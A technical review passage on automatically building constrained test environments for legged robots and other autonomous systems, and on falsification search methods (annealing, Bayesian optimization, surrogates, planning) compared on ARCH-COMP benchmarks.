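| Small grid | 73 | 0.0003 s | 14 | 3 |
| Two-door rescue | 8 | 0.0001 s | 2 | 2 |
| Motion primitives | 106 | 0.0005 s | 15 | 3 |
| Refuelling | 1,014 | 0.87 s | 199 | 2 |
| Mars mission | 13,178 | 46.6 s | 1,641 | 2 |

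The real robot's runs in the rescue and motion-primitive tests came from the 2022 game. The group later solved both tests again with the new program in simulation, and the robot behaved in much the same way. In the simulated motion-primitive test, it stood twice, jumped and then lay down before it could get through.

Refuelling is the first test in the table whose constraints a person would struggle to find. Fuel is part of the state, so each cell appears in the product graph once for every fuel level the robot can have there. A single wall therefore accounts for many cuts, and the 199 cuts correspond to eight blocked transitions, each blocked in both directions. The walls have to leave a route on which the robot reaches the lower rows nearly out of fuel but can still get to the station. According to the thesis chapter, nobody would easily spot this layout by looking at the grid.

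For the Mars mission, the product graph has 4,073 nodes and 17,251 edges, and the program has more than 1.6 million constraints. Building the graph took 75.8 seconds, longer than solving the program. The layout uses the fuel limit to make the robot collect ice. The obstacles force the robot to visit the refuelling station in the top-right corner at least once, and it can reach the station without running out of fuel only by crossing the cells with ice. The trial on the real robot used the single-route layout, not the one in the table.

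The experiments were demonstrations and were not designed to measure how often a robot would fail in these layouts. A handful of successful runs is too few to estimate that rate.

### Using a moving test agent

A second robot can do the blocking in place of a door. It can stand in only one cell at a time and has to walk between cells, so it may be unable to carry out a set of cuts that would be easy with doors. The group deals with this in a loop:

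1. Solve the program, with an added preference for cuts that the agent can cover from few cells. Fixed obstacles can stand only where the agent can't go.
2. Turn the cuts into a specification for the agent. If the table blocks the move from *s* to *s*′ at some stage, the agent must be in *s*′ whenever the system is in *s* at that stage. It must not block any other move or walk into the system, and if it closes off every way to the goal, it must move away at its next step.
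3. Ask a synthesis tool, TuLiP, for a strategy that lets the agent meet this specification whatever the system does.
4. If no such strategy exists, rule out this set of cuts and return to step 1.

To rule out a set *C*, the program adds the condition that the next solution has at least one cut outside *C*:

Σ *d*ₑ (over all edges) − Σ *d*ₑ (over the edges in *C*) ≥ 1.

If the best sets of cuts are all impossible for the agent, the loop tries sets that leave fewer routes. If it runs out of sets, it reports that no test exists.

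One simulated maze shows why the loop is necessary. The system has to visit three places before its goal, and the agent can only stand still or walk up the middle column. In one rejected solution, the agent had to stand directly in front of the system, where it blocked every visible path. If the agent stayed, the system had no reason to go back and look for another way, but if the agent moved, the system could walk straight past and miss one of the three places. The loop rejected four sets of cuts before it found one that worked. In that solution, the agent starts at the bottom of the column and moves up as the system makes progress, which steers the system through one place after another. The agent then walks off the grid, because staying would block a move that the table leaves open.

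In a second maze, which the group ran on two real A1s, the loop rejected eight sets. The system first took the upper path and visited one of the two required places. The agent then blocked it on that path, and again when it tried the centre. The system then took the lower path, visited the other place, and reached the goal without further interference. If the system had started with the lower path, the agent would have blocked it on that side.

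A third test combined a fixed obstacle near the start with an agent patrolling the centre column. The agent kept the system from crossing until the system had too little fuel to go directly to the goal and had to refuel first. This test required no rejections.

Finding the agent's strategy took 100 seconds for the first maze, about 7 for the second and about 16 for the patrol, which was longer than solving the program took in all three tests.

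This part is less automatic than the rest, partly because the tester has to work out, separately for each test, which cells would let the agent block every path to the goal. The specification also makes the system and the agent take turns moving, but two walking robots move at the same time, so the agent might arrive a moment late, which can't happen in the model.

### What the method depends on

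The method needs a discrete model of the moves the system can make, but no model of its controller, motors or balance, so Graebener and colleagues call it "gray-box."

The robot's lower-level controllers must carry out the moves as modelled. On the A1, a separate software layer handles walking, jumping, lying and standing, and runs its control and sensing a thousand times per second. Each of these actions is a single step in the test model. If the robot slips into a neighbouring cell or squeezes past the end of a barrier, its run is no longer a path in the product graph, and the no-bypass proof doesn't apply to it.

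The computation also fixes one starting state. A tester who wants the robot to start in a different cell has to compute a new test, but shifting the start by a few centimetres within the same cell does not change the state in the model.

The size of the product graph also limits the computation. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* proves that finding the best cuts is NP-hard for both fixed and reactive obstacles. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the graph's size.

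The proof shows that a fast method for finding cuts would also solve 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*". The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. The proof builds a graph with one section per clause, placed end to end. In each section, every variable has a node with one edge leading in and one leading out, and removing the bypass paths requires cutting one of the two. Cutting the outgoing edge sets the variable to true, and cutting the incoming edge sets it to false. Since a fixed obstacle is the same everywhere, the variable has the same value in every section. A route through a section survives only if its clause is true, so a route through the whole graph exists only if all the clauses are true.

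An NP-hard problem can still be manageable at the sizes a tester cares about. To find out where the difficulty starts, the group ran the program on random grids, 20 for each size, on an ordinary Apple computer. The solver had ten minutes to find any valid layout. The hardest specifications contained delayed reactions, such as "after collecting a sample, drop it off at some point". With reactive obstacles, the solver succeeded on this share of the grids:

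| Reactions in the specification | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% | 15% | 0% |

The length of the specification matters more than the size of the map. Increasing the number of reactions from one to three raises the number of stages from 6 to 68, and each stage adds another copy of the grid to the product graph. For three reactions on the largest grid, building the graph alone took more than 14 minutes, although the group's code for this step is basic and faster techniques exist. Safety rules require much less computation. With one place to visit and up to three kinds of cell to avoid, the solver found a layout for every grid.

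The average times in these experiments are often longer than the solver needed to find the best layout. After finding a valid layout, it had one more minute to prove that the layout was the best, and many averages are close to 60 seconds because it used the whole minute. Often it had already found the best layout but couldn't prove it in time.

Letting the cuts take fractional values would make the program easy to solve, but fractional cuts are meaningless as obstacles. Giving the whole problem to a standard synthesis tool doesn't help either, because the tool would need a separate state for every combination of blocked and open moves, and each additional move doubles the number of combinations.

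### The Floras package

The group has released the method as Floras, an open-source Python package. The tester describes the system as a list of states and transitions or, for a grid, as a plain text file in which a space is a free cell and an asterisk is an obstacle. The two objectives are short formulas such as F(T) for "eventually T". A settings file can hold all of this, along with the choice between static and reactive obstacles, and a single command runs the computation. Floras solves the optimization problem with Gurobi, a commercial solver with a free licence for academic use, so a company would probably have to pay for it.

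The example in the Floras tutorial is the grid with three checkpoints. Floras solves it in about 0.05 seconds on a laptop and finds a flow of 3. The four walls are the same as in the thesis chapter, but Floras lists 30 cuts instead of 14 because the tutorial's model lets the robot keep moving after it reaches a goal. The extra cuts are for the same walls in the two stages where the robot has already reached a goal.

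The output is the number of separate routes and a list of blocked moves, each with the stage at which it is blocked. For example, the move from B2 to A2 might be blocked before the robot has visited a checkpoint. The output doesn't include the cell width, the wall thickness or, for a reactive obstacle, how long it takes to close. The tester has to supply these before anyone can simulate the test.

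## Turning the constrained test into a search problem

The tester can either fix each quantity that the computed test leaves out, such as wall thickness or floor friction, or give it a range for the search to explore.

### Listing what the computed test leaves open

A search needs a short list of variables. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2023) notes that the full state of an environment may be infinitely large, so it limits the tester to a *feasible test space*, which contains only what the tester can model. A test is then one point in that space, such as a particular set of obstacle positions.

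*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) turns a description into a parameter space in steps. A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A *logical* scenario lists the parameters with their ranges or distributions, and a *concrete* scenario gives each parameter one value. A set of cuts falls between the functional and logical levels because it specifies which moves are blocked but contains no physical quantities.

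Karunakaran and colleagues tested the emergency braking system that comes with CARLA, a driving simulator. Their logical scenario had five parameters:

| Parameter | Distribution | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the car's starting position | uniform, 1 to 10 m | 10 |
| Shift in the pedestrian's starting position | uniform, 3 to 4.5 m | 4 |
| Pedestrian's speed | normal, centred on 1.46 m/s | 25 |
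| Pedestrian's acceleration | uniform, 0 to 0.1 m/s² | 10 |
| Weather | presets in the simulator | 10 |

These values give 100,000 concrete scenarios. The paper's estimate of about 249,000 is based on twelve values for every parameter. A sixth parameter with ten values would raise the total from 100,000 to a million, so each added parameter needs a reason.

For a Caltech test, the tester can list the physical object that carries out each cut and the numbers that describe it. In the refuelling test, these numbers include the walls' exact positions and thicknesses. The tester can also vary the robot's starting position and heading within its first cell, its fuel use per metre, and the floor's friction. A door or a test agent adds its speed and the moment it starts to move. Whether the obstacles appear all at once or one by one can be a search parameter too, since it affects how early the robot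 sees them.

Some quantities, such as the speed of a test agent, change during a run. The usual solution, as Ramezani (2022) describes it in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, is to search over a few parameters that determine the signal's type and shape. For example, Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020), in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, hold each input constant between a few control points. With five control points each, a car's throttle and brake become ten numbers.

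### Setting the ranges

The ranges must preserve the cuts. A wall must not shift so far that the robot can squeeze past it, and the starting position must stay inside its cell.

The ranges should also exclude settings that no robot could pass. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis* rules out requirements that the system could never satisfy, because any test of such a requirement would be hard. The Caltech method proves that a route to the goal exists, but only on a grid that doesn't model friction, so the proof doesn't show that a legged robot can walk the route on ice. One practical check is to run a slow, cautious controller at the extremes of the ranges. If it passes, the test is passable there, but a failure is inconclusive because a better controller might succeed.

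Within these limits, the ranges should match the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the robot will have to work. Their end points matter because, as Ramezani notes, extreme values often falsify a requirement. If the worst case found has the lowest friction in the range, a slightly lower friction would probably have been worse, so the tester needs a reason for ending the range there.

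Sampling from a distribution can limit the search even when no range is stated. The normal distribution for the pedestrian's speed has no end points, but a sample of 25 values around 1.46 m/s will almost certainly not include someone running at 3 m/s. A search over those values would then miss any failure that only a running pedestrian would cause.

### The combined problem

Neither Caltech paper writes the search as a formula. The version here combines the conditions in Graebener and colleagues with the usual objective of falsification. Let *C* be the set of cuts, θ the list of search parameters and Θ their permitted ranges. Simulating the system with these cuts and settings produces a run. Let ρₛ(*C*, θ) be the robustness of the system objective on that run, and ρₜ(*C*, θ) the robustness of the test objective. The problem is then to

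minimize ρₛ(*C*, θ) over θ in Θ,

subject to three conditions:

1. The test environment carries out *C*, blocking the listed moves at the listed stages and no others.
2. The four fairness assumptions hold throughout the run.
3. The run shows the test behaviour: ρₜ(*C*, θ) > 0.

A setting that meets all three conditions is *admissible*, and an admissible setting with ρₛ below zero produces a failure the tester is looking for. The cuts and the system under test stay fixed during the search. If the simulator adds random sensor noise, its random seed belongs in θ, since otherwise the same setting could pass in one run and fail in the next.

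Computing the cuts first makes the search easier to start, because the cuts guarantee that every successful run meets condition 3. One ordinary run that is fair and successful is therefore an admissible starting point.

### Making the score informative

The objectives describe steps on a grid, while robustness needs physical quantities and a deadline. For the refuelling robot, the system objective could become

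◇[0,*T*] (*d* < 0.3) ∧ □[0,*T*] (fuel > 0),

where *d* is the distance to the goal in metres and *T* is the deadline in seconds. The deadline has to allow for the detour that the walls impose. If the tester took it from a run on the open grid, even a correct robot might fail.

The second part of the formula scores the lowest fuel level in the run. The test objective requires less than two units of fuel in the lower rows, so every run that shows the behaviour scores below 2. The walls therefore bring the robot close to failure before the search changes anything. In the grid model, however, fuel comes in whole units, so all such runs score exactly 1 unless the tank empties, and the score can't guide a search toward more dangerous settings. The simulator should therefore drain the tank continuously, at a rate that depends on how the robot walks.

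The first part has a similar problem because it scores the robot's closest approach to the goal. Any robot that reaches the exact centre scores 0.3, whether it arrives with a minute left or a second. For runs in which the robot reaches the goal, the tester can instead use the remaining time as the score, which is also positive for a success and falls as the robot gets slower.

### Failures before the behaviour appears

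Condition 3 excludes only failures that happen too early, which a plain search for the lowest score would often select. Suppose the goal is ten metres from the start. A robot that falls over at once scores 0.3 − 10 = −9.7. A robot that completes the detour and then gets stuck two metres from the goal scores 0.3 − 2 = −1.7. The plain search would select the fall, although the other run reveals more about the robot's decisions.

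One response is to drop condition 3 and count every failure, since a fall near the start is a real fault if the robot will have to walk on such floors. But the search may return that fault repeatedly, and the tester could have found it without computing any cuts.

Keeping condition 3 avoids this, but it can exclude too much. In the two-door rescue, the test objective ◇door1 ∧ ◇door2 becomes true only when the robot reaches the second door. A robot that stumbles when the first door shuts in front of it never reaches the second, so condition 3 discards the failure that the closing door was meant to expose. In that case, the tester should use a weaker condition, such as "a door has started to close on the robot's route". For the refuelling robot, condition 3 works as written, because the robot runs low on fuel before it has to enter the station.

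A third option is to search in two stages, first for settings that bring the system to the decision, and then among those settings for the lowest ρₛ. The same tool can do both. Sato and colleagues note that finding a run that satisfies a formula is the same task as falsifying its negation. In a constrained test, the first stage may need only one successful run. The second stage varies the settings of that run and sets aside any new run that fails early. It can miss a separate group of dangerous settings far from its starting point, so it should start from several points.

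Some simulators can save the complete state of a run, including the controller's memory. The second stage can then restart from the moment of decision and vary only what comes later, such as how fast the door closes. This makes each run shorter.

If early failures are common, searching in two stages is probably the best use of a limited simulation budget. The tester should still list the early failures separately and fix the frequent ones first, because they prevent the search from reaching the decision.

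### Enforcing the conditions

The right way to enforce a condition depends on when the tester can check it and whether the violation has a size. Sato and colleagues take these distinctions from a general classification of constraints in optimization. Applied to a constrained test, they look like this:

| Condition | When the tester can check it | Size of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts inside its first cell | Before the run | Metres |
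| The door closed before the robot committed to going through | After the run | Seconds or metres |
| The robot made no blocked move | After the run | Yes or no only |
| The run showed the test behaviour | After the run | Robustness |

The simplest method is to reject any candidate that breaks a condition. Rejecting a candidate before a run takes almost no computation, but rejecting it afterward wastes a simulation. If only one setting in fifty is admissible, 1,000 runs yield about 20 useful ones. Rejection also does not guide the search. It suits yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a simulator error let the robot walk through a wall.

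A *penalty* adds the size of the violation, *v*, multiplied by a weight, λ, to the score, so the search minimizes ρₛ + λ*v*. Suppose an unfair setting, in which the door closes 0.2 seconds too late, scores −3, and the worst fair setting scores −0.5. The fair setting has the lower total only if −3 + 0.2λ is greater than −0.5, which means λ must be above 12.5. The tester doesn't know these scores in advance. If λ is too small, the search settles on unfair settings, and if it is very large, the search may avoid the edge of fairness, where many of the interesting failures probably lie. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* studies penalties for limits on a system's inputs.

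The tester can also reshape the search space so that it contains no invalid candidates. Suppose a test agent must leave its post at time *a* and return at a later time *b*. Picking *a* and *b* separately would put many pairs in the wrong order, so the search can instead pick *a* and the length of the absence, which ensures that *b* comes after *a*. Sato and colleagues cite a 2020 method that transforms the search space this way for constraints on inputs.

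Reshaping normally works only for conditions that the tester can check in advance, but a good choice of variable can extend it to some that depend on the robot's behavior. For example, if the search varies the time at which a door closes, whether the test is fair depends on how fast the robot walks. The search can instead vary the robot's distance from the door when the door starts to close, with the tester setting a minimum that leaves even a robot at full speed room to stop.

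Another method ranks the candidates on each condition separately. It also solves a problem that arises when the conditions have different units.

### The scale problem

A tester could combine the requirements in one formula and look for a run that shows the behaviour, respects the fairness assumptions and violates the system objective. Sato and colleagues use the term *conjunctive synthesis* for finding an input whose run satisfies several requirements at once. The goal is to raise the lowest of the requirements' separate scores above zero.

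This rule has a weakness called the *scale problem*, which appeared earlier with the limits on speed and engine rotation in the transmission benchmark. The refuelling robot's system objective has it too. Its goal part never scores above 0.3, so in a run that reaches the centre of the goal, the total stays at 0.3 until the fuel drops below 0.3 units. Reducing the lowest fuel level from 1.5 to 0.5 therefore leaves the total unchanged, even though it brings the robot closer to running out.

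Sato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car whose new engine needs a gentle first drive. Within 30 seconds, the car has to reach third gear while the engine stays below 2,400 revolutions per minute and the speed below 60. They compare three candidate inputs:

| Input | Engine score | Speed score | Gear score | Smallest score | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brake, no throttle | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
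| Moderate throttle, no brake | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| Third candidate | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

The car with its brake fully on has the smallest score, so it ranks as the best candidate even though it is the furthest from what the engineers want. The second car exceeds the engine limit by only nine revolutions and meets the other two requirements, but it ranks second because engine speeds are much larger numbers than gears.

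The last column comes from *multiple constraint ranking*, a method that other researchers published in 2017. It treats one requirement as the objective, here the engine limit, and the others as constraints. It then ranks the candidates in the current batch in several ways and adds up the ranks:

- by how many constraints they violate;
- on each constraint, by the size of the violation, with all candidates that satisfy it sharing first place;
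- by the objective, but only if at least one candidate in the batch satisfies every constraint.

The lowest sum is best. The second car ranks first on speed, gear and number of violations, and second on engine speed, so its sum is 5. Ranks have no units, so no requirement can dominate the sum because of its scale.

Sato and colleagues combined this ranking with a standard search algorithm and compared it with two versions of Breach, an existing falsification tool. Each method had 20 attempts at each task, with up to 600 seconds per attempt. They also tried each requirement in turn as the objective. These are the successes out of 20 on five of their eight tasks:

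| Task | Better version of Breach | Ranking, best objective | Ranking, worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle drive, limit 2,500 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gentle drive, limit 2,400 | 7 | 19 | 6 |
| Gentle drive, limit 2,300 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Fuel controller | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Wind turbine | 16 | 20 | 19 |

On the other three tasks, where the scale problem was less severe, ranking with the best objective did about as well as Breach. On the hardest task, Breach's failed attempts usually ended before time ran out because the score had stopped improving. The gear score had become the smallest, and small changes to the input did not raise it.

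The best-objective column somewhat overstates the results a tester could expect, because a tester wouldn't know in advance which objective to pick. With the limit at 2,300, choosing the gear as the objective gave no successes. Sato and colleagues recommend choosing the requirement that seems hardest to satisfy. In a constrained test, that requirement is probably the failure itself, which is already the objective in the combined problem, with fairness and the test behaviour as constraints. The ranking method therefore fits the problem well, although these experiments used benchmark models without computed test environments.

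The ranking method was one of several attempts to solve the scale problem. Methods from 2017 and 2019 rescale the parts of a formula automatically. Another 2019 method chooses which part to work on at each step instead of combining the scores, but it handles only certain formulas, which don't include those used in conjunctive synthesis. Two years after the ranking experiments, Ramezani's thesis presented a way to use several robustness measures in one search, which could help when one of them is flat.

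Other researchers still set the scale by hand. Karunakaran and colleagues counted the moments when the car was dangerously close to the pedestrian and squeezed the count into a range from −0.01 to 0.01, because large values interfered with learning. They found those limits by experiment, so a tester using this approach may have to repeat the tuning for each new test.

### Other sets of cuts

The search finds a worst case for one set of cuts, and the optimization that produced those cuts did not account for difficulty. Another set may have a lower *V*(*C*), where *V*(*C*) is the lowest admissible robustness for the cuts *C*. For example, the small grid with three checkpoints has a mirror-image layout that scores equally well in the optimization, but a robot with a fault in its left turns might pass one layout and fail the other.

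A search can also miss part of a single test, because the system chooses its own route. If the robot in the two-door rescue always leaves through door 2, door 2 is always the one that closes, and the search never covers what happens at door 1. The tester should check which routes the runs took and, if necessary, look for starting positions that make the robot choose a different one.

To get another set of cuts, the tester can reuse the condition from *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* that the next solution must contain at least one cut outside *C*. The old layout with one unnecessary wall added also meets this condition. The solver favors fewer cuts, so it returns the equally good layouts first, but after that the tester should check for old layouts with extra walls. Each additional layout also uses part of the simulation budget.

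Badithela and colleagues suggested that falsification could refine the test environments, but they did not describe a procedure. The conditions of the combined problem suggest one:

| Result of the search | Likely reason | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gets past a blocked boundary | A gap in the wall, or a move missing from the model | Close the gap, or add the move to the model and recompute the cuts |
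| The worst case is a door closing on a committed robot | The range includes unfair timings | Tighten the range and keep the cuts |
| No run reaches the decision | Early faults, harsh settings or unworkable cuts | Repair the faults or use milder ranges; if neither helps, exclude the cuts and solve again |
| The worst case is at the edge of a range | The range may be too narrow | Extend it as far as fairness and the operational domain allow |
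| Every admissible run passes by a wide margin | The layout may be easy for this system | Search another set of cuts |
| The system fails in an admissible run | A fault in the system | Repair it, repeat the same setting, then search again |

A tester who narrows a range after seeing a failure may be hiding a real fault. Each change therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the failure, such as a measured stopping distance, and the excluded setting should stay in the test log.

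## Choosing and running a search method

The tester now has a score to minimize, a range for each parameter and a list of conditions, and needs a rule for picking the next setting to simulate. Many such rules exist, and much of the evidence on how they compare comes from ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition between falsification tools.

### How the competition compares methods

The organisers supply simulated systems, such as an automatic transmission, a line of five cars and a pacemaker, each with requirements in temporal logic. Most tools rely partly on chance, so each tool makes ten attempts to break each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The results give the number of successful attempts and the mean number of simulations they took. Failed attempts don't count towards the mean, so a tool that succeeds once by luck can look fast. The teams use their own computers, which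 makes running times hard to compare.

There are two input formats. In the free format, each team decides how to build the input signals within the permitted values. In the fixed format, the organisers prescribe the shape of the signals, for example a throttle that can jump only every five seconds and stays constant in between.

The input format can matter more than the search method. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for plain random sampling on a requirement that the transmission stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling found a violation in only one of ten attempts in the free format, after 923 simulations, but in every attempt in the fixed format, after 20.5 simulations on average. This is probably because sudden jumps in the throttle make quick gear changes easier to provoke. A tester who lets a door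 move only at a steady speed may similarly rule out the jerky movement that would make the robot fail.

The competition measures how soon a tool finds any failure. A search for the worst case has to continue after that, so the fastest tool may not reach the lowest score.

### Random sampling

Uniform random sampling draws each setting independently from the permitted ranges. It doesn't use the results of earlier runs, but it requires no assumptions about the system, and the tester can spread the runs over as many computers as are available.

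Random search can miss rare failures. If 1 per cent of settings fail, 300 runs have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. If one setting in 10,000 fails, 1,500 runs have about an 86 per cent chance of finding none.

A first batch of random runs is worthwhile in a constrained test even if the tester plans to use a cleverer search method later. The runs give a rough idea of how many settings are admissible and which routes the robot takes, and they provide a baseline for judging that method.

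### Simulated annealing and evolutionary search

*Simulated annealing* makes small changes to one setting and usually keeps those that lower the score. It sometimes accepts a worse setting, which lets it escape from a *local minimum*, a setting that scores lower than its neighbours but isn't the lowest overall. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out the standard algorithm. In the notation of the combined problem, it works like this:

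1. Pick a random setting θ, simulate it and compute its robustness ρ.
2. Change θ slightly to get θ′, simulate that and compute ρ′.
3. Let Δ = ρ′ − ρ. If Δ is negative, move to θ′. Otherwise, move to θ′ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a number called the temperature.
4. Lower *T* a little.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then go back to step 1 with a new random setting and the original temperature.
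6. Stop when the simulation budget runs out.

Suppose the score is the time left when the robot reaches its goal. The current setting leaves 5 seconds and the new one leaves 6, so Δ = 1. At a temperature of 2, the search accepts the worse setting with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. At 0.25, the probability is below 2 per cent. The search therefore accepts fewer worse settings as the temperature falls. The temperature has the same units as the score, so a value that works for a score in seconds may not work for one in metres.

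The version Shi and colleagues describe also stops at the first negative score. To look for the worst case, the tester should remove that rule and save the lowest admissible score across all restarts.

ATheNA, a competition tool, uses simulated annealing with a partly handwritten score. For the requirement that the car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds, its developers rewarded high throttle and little braking. This was the right hint, but ATheNA still found no violation in any of its ten attempts. Only a tiny region of inputs violates the requirement. In one pair of simulated runs, full throttle throughout took the car to 120.2, while easing off late in the window kept the peak at 119.6. Simulated annealing makes small random changes to several input values at once, which rarely push all of them to their limits.

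*Evolutionary search* keeps a group of settings instead of one. In each round it discards the settings furthest from failure, combines pairs of the others and makes random changes. It can handle discrete parameters, such as whether obstacles appear all at once or one by one, which many other optimizers can't handle without adaptation. Both methods suit fast simulations, because they may use hundreds of runs on small steps.

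### Bayesian optimization

When each simulation takes minutes or hours, it makes sense to use more computation to choose the next run. *Bayesian optimization* fits a statistical model, usually a *Gaussian process*, to the scores so far. The model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested setting. The method then tests a setting where a low score is plausible because either the prediction is low or the uncertainty is high.

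The model normally assumes that similar settings have similar scores. It also needs a fixed number of continuous parameters, which can be awkward. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues wanted to place three obstacles on a winding track. The track isn't a rectangle in ordinary coordinates, so they had to describe each position by its distance along the track and its closeness to the right-hand edge before they could use Bayesian optimization.

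It works well for a constrained test with a slow simulator and a few continuous parameters, provided the robot makes the same decisions throughout their range.

### Surrogate models refined by real runs

A *surrogate* is an approximation of the system that takes less computation to run. The search looks for a failure in the surrogate, then runs the same input on the real simulator. If the system passes, the new run becomes training data for a better surrogate, and the search starts again.

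Competition tools build surrogates in different ways. ARIsTEO, designed for models that take hours per simulation, predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. FlexiFal uses a decision tree, which splits the settings into regions with one predicted score each. FReaK fits a linear model in transformed variables, then finds the run with the lowest robustness by solving a mixed-integer linear program, the same type of problem used to compute the cuts.

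FReaK was very effective in the 2025 results from Khandait and colleagues. One requirement is that a car's speed must stay below 50 for the first eight seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. In the free format, random sampling needed 251 simulations on average to find a violation, while FReaK needed about six. FReaK was also the only tool to find a failure in a steam condenser with a neural-network controller. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

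A search that relies on a poor surrogate can do worse than random sampling. In the fixed format in 2026, ARIsTEO found a violation of the same speed requirement in four of ten attempts, with a mean of 982 simulations. Random sampling found one in all ten, with a mean of 472.

If a neural network makes the controller slow, a simple program can imitate just the controller, rather than the whole system, during the search. Shi and colleagues tried this on eight control systems. Combined with a rule for choosing which requirement to attack, the method found a single violation 12.8 times faster than PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool.

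In a constrained test, the surrogate also has to reproduce the robot's choices. A surrogate that predicts the robot's speed to within a few per cent but sends it to the wrong door is simulating a different test, so the tester should compare the surrogate's routes, as well as its scores, with the robot's.

### Learned automata and model checking

FalCAuN, another competition tool, learns a finite-state machine that approximates the system from the system's behaviour. It allows only a few input values at regular intervals, for example a throttle of 0, 50 or 100 every two seconds, and sorts the outputs into a few bands. A *model checker* then searches the machine's possible behaviours for one that violates the formula. The tool can reuse the machine for other requirements on the same system.

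Restricting the inputs to extreme values can help a search find a failure, but it can also exclude the failure entirely. FalCAuN, which restricts inputs this way, broke the speed limit of 120 in every attempt, with about 448 simulations, while random sampling never did. But on the requirement with an engine limit of 3,000 and a speed limit of 50, FalCAuN found no failure in the free format, although random sampling found one every time. This approach can also miss what happens between two observation points.

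This approach works well when the controller has clear modes and the tester has many requirements to check. It works less well when a failure depends on small timing differences, such as whether a door closes at 3.1 or 3.2 seconds, because finer time steps make the machine much larger.

### Tree search and reinforcement learning

The methods described so far usually choose a whole setting before the run starts. A search can also build the run piece by piece. It simulates a few seconds, injects a disturbance, simulates a few more, and keeps the partial runs in a tree so that it can return to a promising one and try a different disturbance.

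Elimelech and colleagues point out that these methods work well for requirements such as "never collide", because a single violation is enough to show failure. The methods are poorly suited to tasks that the system completes only at the end of a run, since every partial run looks like a failure until then. A constrained test always has a goal to reach, so the tester would need a score for partial progress.

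*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy that observes the system and chooses the next disturbance. CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, rewards its policy at each step according to how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation. This gives the policy feedback during the run instead of a single score at the end.

In a constrained test, such a policy might control a test agent's speed or when a door starts to close, but it must leave the cuts unchanged.

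ForeSee uses tree search on the formula that expresses the requirement. It tries different parts of the formula, measures which ones lead towards a failure, and searches those more. This method is designed to avoid the scale problem.

### Planning over changes to the environment

Elimelech and colleagues use an idea from robot motion planning to search through environments. Their test system was a simulated car with a laser scanner and a neural-network controller, trained to drive along a winding track without hitting anything. The search had to place three round obstacles so that the car would crash. Their most efficient version on the longest track works like this:

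1. Simulate one layout of obstacles and save the car's path and sensor readings.
2. Choose a saved layout to modify. In 80 per cent of rounds, pick one in which the car came closest to a collision. In the rest, draw a random layout and pick the saved one most similar to it.
3. Move a randomly chosen group of the obstacles by random amounts.
4. Find the first moment at which the car would have sensed the change. Keep the old run up to that point and simulate only what follows.
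5. Save the new layout, and repeat until the car crashes.

The random choice in step 2 stops the search from spending all its time around one near miss. Occasionally moving all three obstacles in step 3 also helps the search escape a dead end.

The study compared this method with others on three tracks, with 20 attempts each. These are the average costs of finding a crash on the shortest and longest tracks, where a control step is one round of sensing and steering:

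| Method | Layouts, short track | Control steps, short track | Layouts, long track | Control steps, long track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 84 | 3,009 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 3,457 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimization | 59 | 2,199 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Planning, near misses only | 78 | 2,509 | 143 | 10,372 |
| Planning with exploration | 57 | 1,766 | 110 | 7,518 |

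On the short track, planning with exploration was only slightly better than Bayesian optimization. On the long track, it needed about half as many control steps, partly because it tried fewer layouts and partly because it reused the beginnings of old runs. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the genetic algorithm had a population of only four and Bayesian optimization used a software package's default settings. Tuned versions might do better. Elimelech and colleagues don't expect their method to perform best in every case.

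This method is the closest match to a constrained test of all the methods here, because it changes the surroundings and treats the controller as a black box. The tester would have to limit step 3 to changes that preserve the cuts. The savings should be largest when the decision comes late in the run. In the two-door rescue, for example, changing how fast the door closes on the way back doesn't affect the walk to the beaver. Changing the floor friction saves nothing, because it affects every step from the start.

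### Benchmarks on which the methods differ

No method does best across the competition, and Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner in either year. The 2026 results below use the fixed format. Each cell shows successes out of ten attempts, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. GLLMPro, in the last column, uses a language model to propose inputs.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | PSY-TaLiRo | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
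|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 | 0 | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Gap between last two cars regularly reaches 15 | 10 (12) | 10 (84) | 10 (15) | 0 | 10 (4) | 10 (1) |
| Same gap regularly stays at 8 or more for 5 s | 0 | 1 (557) | 1 (1,387) | 8 (523) | 8 (44) | no result |
| Nested timing rule for the line of cars | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (32) | 10 (52) | 10 (5) | 7 (251) |
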